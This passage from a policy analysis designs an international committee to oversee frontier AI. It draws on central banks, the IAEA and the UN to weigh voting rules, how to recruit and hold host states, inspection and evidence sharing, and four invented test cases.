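These lessons rest on a handful of well-known cases. In the fast ones, the danger was also obvious and arrived within days, and the members mostly agreed that somebody had to act. No procedure would have given the ECB's governors a common view of who should pay for a default. AI incidents will sometimes be like March 2020, with damage that everyone can see. More often the evidence will be a worrying test result that some governments consider decisive and others consider noise, and then the committee will behave more like the ECB in 2014.

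The model body should nevertheless copy the timetable of the fast cases. Staff would have 60 days to send the members a draft on any case, and the members would have ten working days to object, or 48 hours in an emergency. The ordinary process would take up to about 74 days, during which task lengths would grow by a factor of 1.6. If staff missed their deadline, the case would go to the members with the evidence available, so that staff could not block an application by delaying it.

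Publishing a model's weights would need 14 votes in favour, however long they took to arrive, and silence would never count as consent. After an incident, staff could pause a model for 14 days on their own authority, and members would have to vote by video within that time to extend the pause. Delegates would therefore need to be reachable at weekends and free to vote without weeks of consultation at home. The ban on government instructions helps them avoid that consultation, but a delegate from a state with two officials working on AI may still struggle to read a technical report in 48 hours.

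## Getting host states to join and comply

Even a fast committee would achieve little if the main host states did not join. The United States and China together have about 82% of the world's AI computing power, so a committee that included neither would cover less than a fifth of it. Central banks offer little guidance on recruiting members, because the Reserve Banks had no choice about joining and the euro countries wanted the currency. These banks are more useful as examples of what makes members comply after they join.

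### What holds central banks together

| Bond | In the euro area | In an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | National central banks must follow the ECB's instructions | A treaty could require the same, but governments can withdraw from treaties |
| A court | The EU Court of Justice has the last word on EU law | A tribunal, if host states obeyed it |
| Shared capital and profits | National central banks own the ECB and pool the income from issuing euros | A common fund or pool of chips, worth little to a host state |
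| Common currency | A country cannot use the euro and set its own interest rate | No equivalent, though access to chips comes closest |
| Cost of leaving | Bank runs, probable default and a new currency | High for states that import chips and models, low for host states |

Euro-area states comply mainly because their banks depend on central bank loans and because they want to avoid leaving the euro. In June 2015 the European Central Bank's Governing Council refused to raise the limit on emergency loans to Greek banks, which then closed for three weeks. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but the government accepted similar ones about a week later because the alternative was probably to leave the euro.

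Large members have felt the same pressure. In May 2020 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the ECB had not properly justified its government bond purchases, although the EU court had already approved them. The German court ordered the Bundesbank to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB justified the purchases. The ECB let the Bundesbank pass unpublished documents to the German government and parliament, parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The dispute ended quickly because nobody wanted to risk what might happen to the euro without the Bundesbank.

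An AI treaty would create law and perhaps a court, but these bind states only weakly without other ties. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice. It also disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals court by blocking the appointment of new judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A host state that disliked an AI tribunal could likewise withdraw from the treaty or block the appointment of judges.

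### Where governments stand

Stanciuc noted on 22 September that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not joined the call for control of frontier AI. The United Kingdom, France and Japan signed the narrower Paris Declaration in November, so they seem to object more to a new institution than to common testing.

The United States objects to the institution itself. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported at the start of September that a White House official would press the G20, a group of large economies, not to create any new AI oversight bodies. Canada signalled that it would take the opposite position. On 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*,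 2026).

China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on AI safety at about the same time as Donald Trump rejected global AI regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China already has its own organisation to offer, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries among the founders, and cites analysts who see it as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks. A government in that group may see little reason to join a second organisation whose agenda is mostly about American companies.

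The US and China have been readier to deal with each other than with a committee. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A less authoritative report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), adds that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The two countries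 probably prefer two-party deals largely because neither can be outvoted in one.

Britain is trying to broker a wider agreement, now called the Manchester Compact. Stanciuc (2026) reported in September, in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, that the prime minister was presenting the country as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month.

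The announcement proposes no new body and no votes. That makes it easier for Washington to accept, and Burnham borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). It also leaves open who would act if a government or company ignored the compact.

The timetable is slow. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) gives the G20 summit of November 2027 as the target, and reports that Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards earlier. At the pace METR measured, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold by the summit. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China on board.

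### Outvoted or paralysed

A host state that joined the model body would let other governments overrule it on its own companies. About 15 of the committee's 20 or so votes a year would concern individual developers. If American companies drew cases in proportion to their country's share of computing power, 11 of those 15 votes would be about them. If the United States lost one in five of those, it would suffer about two public defeats a year, in a committee where it had less than one vote of 21. In return, the committee would restrain Chinese developers, but Washington would gain little from that unless it believed the restraint was real.

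Rivals have refused such a bargain before. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. States could not veto punishment for breaking its rules. The Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb and expected to lose most UN votes, so it rejected the plan. The IAEA was founded in 1957 with much weaker powers.

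The UN Charter of 1945 encouraged the major powers to join by giving the five permanent members of the Security Council a veto. When smaller states objected at the founding conference, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft to show them what defeating the veto would do to the organisation. The veto worked as an inducement. The US Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations after the First World War, approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, and no permanent member has ever left.

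The drawback of giving the five permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoes is that the Council cannot act against any of them. In February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion, although 11 of the 15 members voted for it and three abstained. If five host states on an AI committee had vetoes and each independently objected to a fifth of all proposals, only 33% would escape a veto. If only the United States and China had vetoes, 64% would. The vetoed proposals would include most of those about the hosts' own companies, which build nearly all frontier models.

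The IAEA has no vetoes, and its Board can decide most matters by simple majority. It kept the nuclear powers as members largely by exempting them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not require inspections in the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons. These states have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection and can leave out any that matter to their security. The treaty's other members accept inspection of all their nuclear material in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament.

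This arrangement has had drawbacks too. India, Pakistan and Israel refused to sign the treaty and built weapons, though all three belong to the IAEA. Enforcement against members has been slow. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant became public in August 2002. The Board voted 27 to 3 to report the country to the Security Council three and a half years later, in February 2006, and the first sanctions came that December. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors at the end of 2002, announced that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb less than four years later.

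An AI body could not exempt host states from inspection the way the nuclear nonproliferation regime exempts five nuclear-armed states. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was worth doing even with those five arsenals uninspected, because each additional nuclear state added to the danger. Most of the danger from frontier AI starts in the host states, so a body that exempted them would have little to inspect.

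The model body should therefore give host states some protection without a veto. A penalty on a host state's developer would need the usual 14 votes and also the support of two of the other four host states, whether or not it was their turn to vote. No host could block a penalty on its own company by itself, and China could not punish an American company with only the backing of states that have no AI industry. If each of the other hosts independently supported a penalty with probability 0.6, at least two would do so 82% of the time. But any three hosts could protect a fourth, and three American allies might do this for the United States.

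The founders must also decide whether to wait for the largest hosts to join before starting. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and it is still not in force. The model body could begin with whichever states ratify and hold seats open for the United States and China. Until those two joined, it would mainly write standards and run tests, and some members would question whether it was worth funding.

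### What membership could offer

Belfield proposes barring states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. The threat is plausible because few companies can supply the chips. By Belfield's count, each of the goods on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The plan would begin with serial numbers and a registry of chips, then add random audits of the chips' locations, along with features built into the chips, and only then tie chip sales to inspections.

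The Montreal Protocol shows that restricting trade with non-members can work. Its members may not import ozone-destroying chemicals from states outside the treaty, and every UN member has now joined. But manufacturers soon found affordable substitutes for those chemicals, and the United States, the largest producer, supported the treaty.

A chip ban puts pressure on importers but not on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government already restricts exports without a treaty. American officials would reasonably ask why they should share control over chip exports with a committee. The best answer is that their control is not complete, since the most advanced chips also depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) shows that the US government already values such partners,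 though that alliance exists for economic security and does not make access to chips conditional on AI safety.

Smuggling weakens this leverage further, since smugglers may have supplied about a third of China's AI chips by the end of 2025. Falling training costs weaken it too. If they drop tenfold a year, as Ball expects, a state with a hundredth of the computing power needed for today's best model could train its equal in two years. That state would still be behind the frontier, but a model that is dangerous today will be no safer in 2028. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many smaller sites, would make the whole proposal much less convincing.

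Published weights may be the largest loophole. A state shut out of the chip trade could download a capable model and run it on far fewer chips than its training required. Ball also points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. The Next Web reported that China presents its low-cost open models as a public good for poorer countries, so governments considering membership already have another source of AI. The committee's control over published weights would close this loophole only if the states where developers publish them had joined.

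**Secure access to models.** A government can cut off a hosted model much faster than a supply of chips. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary, confirmed to parliament that users in the Netherlands and the rest of Europe had abruptly lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of an American export-control decision, with no European say and no right of appeal. States that depend on foreign models would gain a lot from a treaty that stopped one government from doing this alone. The same clause would put off the most important host, the United States, which would have to give up a power it has just used.

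**Shared benefits.** Help with testing and computing would appeal most to states with little of either. Britain has already offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute without requiring them to join anything. A shared pool of chips, paid for mostly by the host states, would be a stronger reason to join. Stanford's *AI Index* counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. A pool of one percent of these, about 171,000, would give each of the model body's 33 non-host states roughly 5,200, enough to test models and run local services but far too few to train a frontier model.

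**Mutual inspection** is the inducement most likely to interest the United States and China, because each wants to know what the other is doing. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991, before either had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, through which each country's inspectors visit the other's plants. At the Security Council in September, according to Xinhua, Dario Amodei asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

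Inspections between rivals last only as long as both want them. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's bases 18 times a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. AI is harder to inspect than missiles. An inspector can count launchers, but a training run can look much like any other large computing job, and a company can copy the resulting model to another country in hours.

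**Market access.** Members could require the committee's approval for models sold in their markets, which would affect American companies even if the United States stayed out. Aviation works partly this way, since airlines cannot open new routes to the United States if their home regulator falls short of international safety standards. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign developers. But the US government has threatened tariffs over European technology rules, and a company may prefer to leave a small market. Models with published weights can also spread without market access.

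No single inducement would bring in every state. Chips and shared benefits attract states that import chips, market access puts pressure on companies, and mutual inspection is the main inducement for the two largest hosts. Mutual inspection should come first, even though the tools for it are not ready, because the other inducements depend on the states that control the chips.

### Evidence that host states guard

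Inspection is also a problem because companies and governments will want to withhold much of what inspectors find from the members who vote on it. In a recent assessment, for example, Anthropic gave METR internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Byrne, a British MP, raised the redactions with Burnham in November as a reason to doubt that the laboratories would accept the new principles.

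Burnham had just suggested that independent experts might be embedded in the laboratories. **Cleared inspectors** like these can see nearly everything while very few people learn the secrets, but both the committee and the host must trust them. That trust is easy to lose. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq as cover for spying, and by the end of the year the Security Council had replaced the inspection agency. Hosts can also abuse their power to choose inspectors. In 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors.

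**Summaries** let every member read something, but members then depend on whoever wrote it. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the Security Council with a summary of American intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Members could not examine the sources, most were unconvinced, and the weapons turned out not to exist. A host state that summarised the evidence about its own developer would meet the same disbelief even when it was telling the truth, so the inspectors should write the summaries and state how much they left out and at whose request.

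**Tiered access** gives vetted members the full file and the rest a shorter one. Suppose 20 staff must read the full file and each reader has a 0.5% chance a year of leaking something. If all 44 members also read it, the chance of a leak that year is 27%. Clearing only the host states' members, the central members and one member per constituency would halve the number of members with access and cut the chance to 19%, but 22 states would have to rely on a partner's account of the most serious cases. That seems a poor trade, though host states worry less about the number of readers than about which governments those readers might be working for.

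Members could avoid some of these drawbacks by asking for access to the model instead of the company's files. Belfield expects independent testers to need controlled access of this kind, and perhaps the weights as well. If regional institutes ran their own tests on a model that stayed on the developer's servers, members would have evidence unfiltered by any host state. However, the developer could learn the test questions, and tests cannot show whether a company hid a training run.

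The model body should combine these methods. Every vetted member could read the full file at a secure site, every state would receive the inspectors' summary, and the tribunal that protects members from removal would rule within ten days on any redaction the inspectors disputed. A host that refused to open the file would often benefit from the default rule, under which a divided committee imposes no penalty. The inspectors should therefore be allowed to report that they could not verify a claim, and the committee to treat the refusal itself as a breach. Finding a breach would still require the votes of two other host states, and each would know that the precedent might later apply to its own companies.

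## Testing a complete design on four decisions

The model body now has rules for seats, votes, deadlines and appointments. Some of these rules may clash in practice, so this section tests them on invented cases alongside two simpler designs that founders might prefer.

One alternative is a council where each of the 38 states has a seat and a veto, which is close to the consensus that the World Internet Conference recommends. The other is a central board of six people with no regional voters. Regional offices send reports to the board, which must answer them in writing. The EU enforces its AI Act against model developers in a similar way.

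All three designs have the same staff, reporting form and deadlines, so only the decision-makers differ.

| | Model body | Consensus council | Central board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 6 central, 4 host and 11 constituency votes | All 38 states | 6 central members |
| Needed to act | 11 of 21 votes, or 14 for some matters | No state objects | 4 of 6, or 3 including the chair |
| Chance that a measure passes | 83% | 46% | 68% |

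The figures for the model body and the board assume that each voter independently supports a measure with probability 0.6. Six people would split three to three 28% of the time, so the chair needs a casting vote. States on the council can let through measures they dislike, so the council's figure assumes each has only a 2% chance of objecting strongly enough to block one. The chance that none of the 38 states objects is then 0.98^38, or 46%. If each state had a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that none objects would be 14%.

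The table shows the likely result of each case if host states cooperate.

| Case | Model body | Consensus council | Central board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revision of testing standards | New tests, with the checks that regions asked for | Last year's tests stay | New tests, perhaps without the checks |
| New model whose home state has no vote | Approval with conditions by day 74 | The home state's regulator decides | Approval with conditions, a few days sooner |
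| Incident needing action within 48 hours | Staff pause the model within hours | No joint pause, but some states act alone | Board pauses the model within hours |
| Access to a protected model | One place per host state and per constituency | Equal access for all, or no deal | Places for the most exposed states |

### The yearly revision of testing standards

Models now solve nearly all of last year's hacking tests, so staff draft harder ones. Regional offices report that AI judges are passing unsafe answers in Kiswahili and Telugu, and ask for human checks, which developers would have to pay for. Members receive the draft tests, the national institutes' results and the regional reports, and have until the last meeting of the year to decide.

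In the model body, the 11 constituencies could add the human checks without help from host states or central members. If members agree on nothing, the staff's draft takes effect, so the hacking tests improve either way. The weak point is that a state that reported the language problem has a two-thirds chance of having no vote that day. It would then have to rely on its partners, who are more likely to help if they speak the same language.

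The board would probably adopt the hacking tests just as quickly, but four members could reject the human checks and the regions could do nothing about it. The reports might also get worse, if the motivation effect that Ehrmann and colleagues found at the Fed applies here. Regional officials who never vote might lose even more interest than Reserve Bank presidents do between turns, because the presidents can expect to vote again within a few years.

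On the council, a single host state could block the human checks to save its developers money, and any other state could block the hacking tests in return. Last year's tests would then stay in force, however far AI had advanced since.

### A new model whose home state has no vote

A developer wants to sell a hosted model that can work for weeks without supervision. No rule covers it, so the members must decide. The developer's home state is one of the five host states, and this month is its turn to sit out. Staff have the usual 60 days to write a draft, using tests by national institutes and evidence from the home government. Members must decide by day 74.

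Sitting out only slightly reduces the home state's chance of securing approval. If its member were certain to vote yes, and each of the other 20 voters supported approval with probability 0.6, approval would have an 87% chance. If another host, also with a 0.6 probability of voting yes, took its place, the chance would be 83%. The developer could gain those four or five points by delaying its application by a month, but it would lose a month of sales. The main weakness is political, because a government would have to explain at home why its rivals had judged its leading company without it.

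The board avoids that complaint by giving no state a vote, but one of its six members may come from a rival state. The council cannot refuse the model, because the model's home state would object. The decision would then fall to that state's own regulator, as it would without a council.

All three designs need access to a model before they can test it. An American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the US government certain models 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. If an international body had to wait until the 30 days ended, its 74-day process would end on day 104. Just Security, a legal journal, found it unclear what happens after the 30 days, so the American review also lacks a clear default rule. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that a classified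 threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had skipped the review.

### An incident that needs action within 48 hours

On a Saturday, AI agents break into hospital booking systems in two member states. Each state sees only its own attack, but central staff see the two reports and realise that the same hosted model is behind both attacks. They have to decide by Monday whether to order the developer to switch it off.

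The model body's staff can pause the AI model without a vote, so the first response is as centralised as the board's. The case also exposes a flaw in the reporting form, which gives states three days to send even the basic facts. A state that suspects a continuing attack should have to report it within hours, by telephone if necessary.

The board could probably act just as fast, because four of its six members would only need to answer their phones. The council would almost certainly miss the deadline. If each government had a 90% chance of giving its delegate instructions over the weekend, the chance that all 38 would do so is about 2%. Treating silence as consent would help, but the developer's home state would be the most likely to object. Individual states could still block the model on their own territory, as Italy did with ChatGPT.

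A real case shows how quickly one host government can act. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from two models. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards, and argued that the method was narrow and had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

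The restrictions lasted 18 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to one of the models before users elsewhere did. Under the model body's rules, a pause would have ended after 14 days unless a majority of the votes cast extended it, and members would have had to give reasons. That procedure is fairer, but the model body would depend on the host state to enforce a pause, whereas the US government could enforce its own order.

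### A dispute over access to a protected model

A developer will not sell its new model openly because the model is so good at finding security flaws. It offers 16 places to member states so that they can repair their own systems first, and all 38 states apply. The committee has 30 days to choose, because a rival may soon release a similar model. The committee receives each state's account of its weak systems and the staff's assessment of how well each state could guard its access.

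Something like this happened in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that Anthropic limited the preview of its Mythos model to roughly 200 organisations, including the US government. The Next Web reported that in late April, Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access, because European banks could not otherwise test their defences against an attacker who had the model. According to The Decoder, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. The EU's own cybersecurity agency began testing a version in September, after months of talks. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the US government was dictating which companies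 could use new models.

The model body needs 14 votes to share out a benefit, including a majority of payers and a majority of recipients. Suppose the benefit is 16 places. The five host states get one each, and staff give the other 11 to the most exposed of the 33 remaining states. If all ten host and central votes support this allocation, it still needs four of the 11 constituency votes. If states vote for it only when they get a place, at least four of the states casting those 11 votes must have one. The chance of that is only 55% if places and turns to vote are unrelated. A more likely deal gives one place to each host and one to each constituency. Every voter then gains something, but a badly exposed state might have to share its place with two that hardly need one.

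The default rule of continuing last year's shares fails here because the model did not exist last year. Until members agree, central staff should use the model to check software for any state that asks, provided the developer allows it.

The board handles this case best, since its members can rank states by need without bargaining over places for their own countries. But the states without a place would have no say, and some would suspect favouritism. On the council, any of the 22 states left out could block the list, so members would either agree on equal access or fail to agree. If they failed, the developer and its home government would choose, as they did in 2026.

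### Evidence and judgment in these results

The council's poor results are the best supported, mainly by Scharpf's study of European farm policy. The ECB's experience with consensus is a weaker guide because its governors can take a majority vote if they fail to agree.

The evidence for acting quickly through staff or a small board comes from March 2020 and the sale of Banco Popular, two cases with little disagreement to overcome.

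Whether the model body is better than the board is mostly a matter of judgment. The case for it rests on research on how Reserve Bank presidents behave with and without a vote, all from one country's central bank. Nobody has compared a federated AI regulator with a central one. If regional offices would report just as carefully without votes, the board is the better choice because it would be smaller and cheaper.

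The forecasts for individual cases are judgment too, since the percentages follow from assumed probabilities.

### How host states could reverse the ranking

In these cases, host states are assumed to join whichever body the founders choose, hand over models for testing and enforce its decisions. Events in 2026 provide evidence both for and against this assumption.

September was the first time Britain's AI Security Institute did not receive a major model before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI had let the institute test its new model before release that same month. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) then reported that the US government wanted to review new American models before the British did. By 12 October, the US government had dropped its objection, according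 to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A day later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the US government had still not published its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell whether it barred sharing them with other governments. In July, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already called the American approach volatile.

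Suppose the United States and China would join only a body in which neither could be outvoted. The council would then include both, while the model body and the board would cover only the 18% of the world's computing power outside those two countries. Multiplying the chance that a proposal passes by the share of computing power it would cover gives a rough measure of each design's reach.

| Assumption about host states | Model body | Consensus council | Central board |
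|---|---|---|---|
| All join and comply | 83% | 46% | 68% |
| The United States and China join only the council | 15% | 46% | 12% |
| The same, and each of the five hosts blocks a fifth of proposals | 15% | 17% | 12% |

The council moves from last place to first if the two largest hosts refuse to risk being outvoted. Its lead nearly disappears if hosts use their power to block measures, and those that still pass would mostly be ones the hosts found easy to accept. The table also counts a weak measure the same as a strict one, which overstates the council's performance.

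The ranking depends much more on the United States than on China. If the United States joined without China, the model body would cover 90% of computing power and have a reach of about 74%, well ahead of the council. If China joined without the United States, the model body's reach would be 23%. Founders who cannot get the United States to accept majority votes should therefore start with a council, even though it will often deadlock.

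### Measures for judging a working committee

Once a committee is running, its own records can replace some of these assumptions. Five measures would show most of what could go wrong.

| Measure | How to count it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Days from notice to decision | From the first notice, including the time staff spend on the draft | Ordinary cases regularly take more than 74 days, or difficult ones take only a few |
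| Share of matters settled by default | Separately for matters that nobody disputed and matters on which members were divided | Defaults settle more than a quarter of the divided matters, or usually favour the same states |
| Link between dissents and home interests | Approval rates for home and foreign developers with similar test results | Host members favour home developers by 20 points or more over three years, or nobody ever dissents |
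| Cases in which a local report changed the outcome | Compare the final decision with a draft that staff filed before the regional reports arrived | None in a year, or all from the same two or three states |
| Attendance and reporting by states without a vote | The same state's record in meetings with and without a vote | Attendance or on-time reports fall by ten points or more without a vote |

The thresholds are guesses, and the committee should revise them after its first two years.

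Some measures would produce clear results much sooner than others. About 15 cases a year would concern individual developers, nearly all from host states. Since one host sits out each time, hosts would cast about 12 votes a year on their own developers and 48 on other countries' developers. If they approved 80% of cases about their own developers and 60% of the others, chance could easily explain the gap after one year but probably not after three. Attendance could be judged after only about a year, because the 33 states in constituencies would have 264 chances to attend in that time, 88 of them with a vote.

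A poor state may also miss meetings because it cannot pay for travel, so it is fairer to compare each state's attendance with and without a vote than to compare it with that of richer states. If a state misses meetings whether or not it has a vote, the committee should offer it money for staff before concluding that it has lost interest.

The most valuable count would be of local reports that changed an outcome, because it tests the main argument for having regional members. Nobody can make this count for the Beige Book, since there is no record of the interest rate the FOMC would have chosen without it. An AI committee could start with its first case and record what it would have decided without the local reports, though staff might write vaguer early drafts if they knew someone would compare them with the final decisions.
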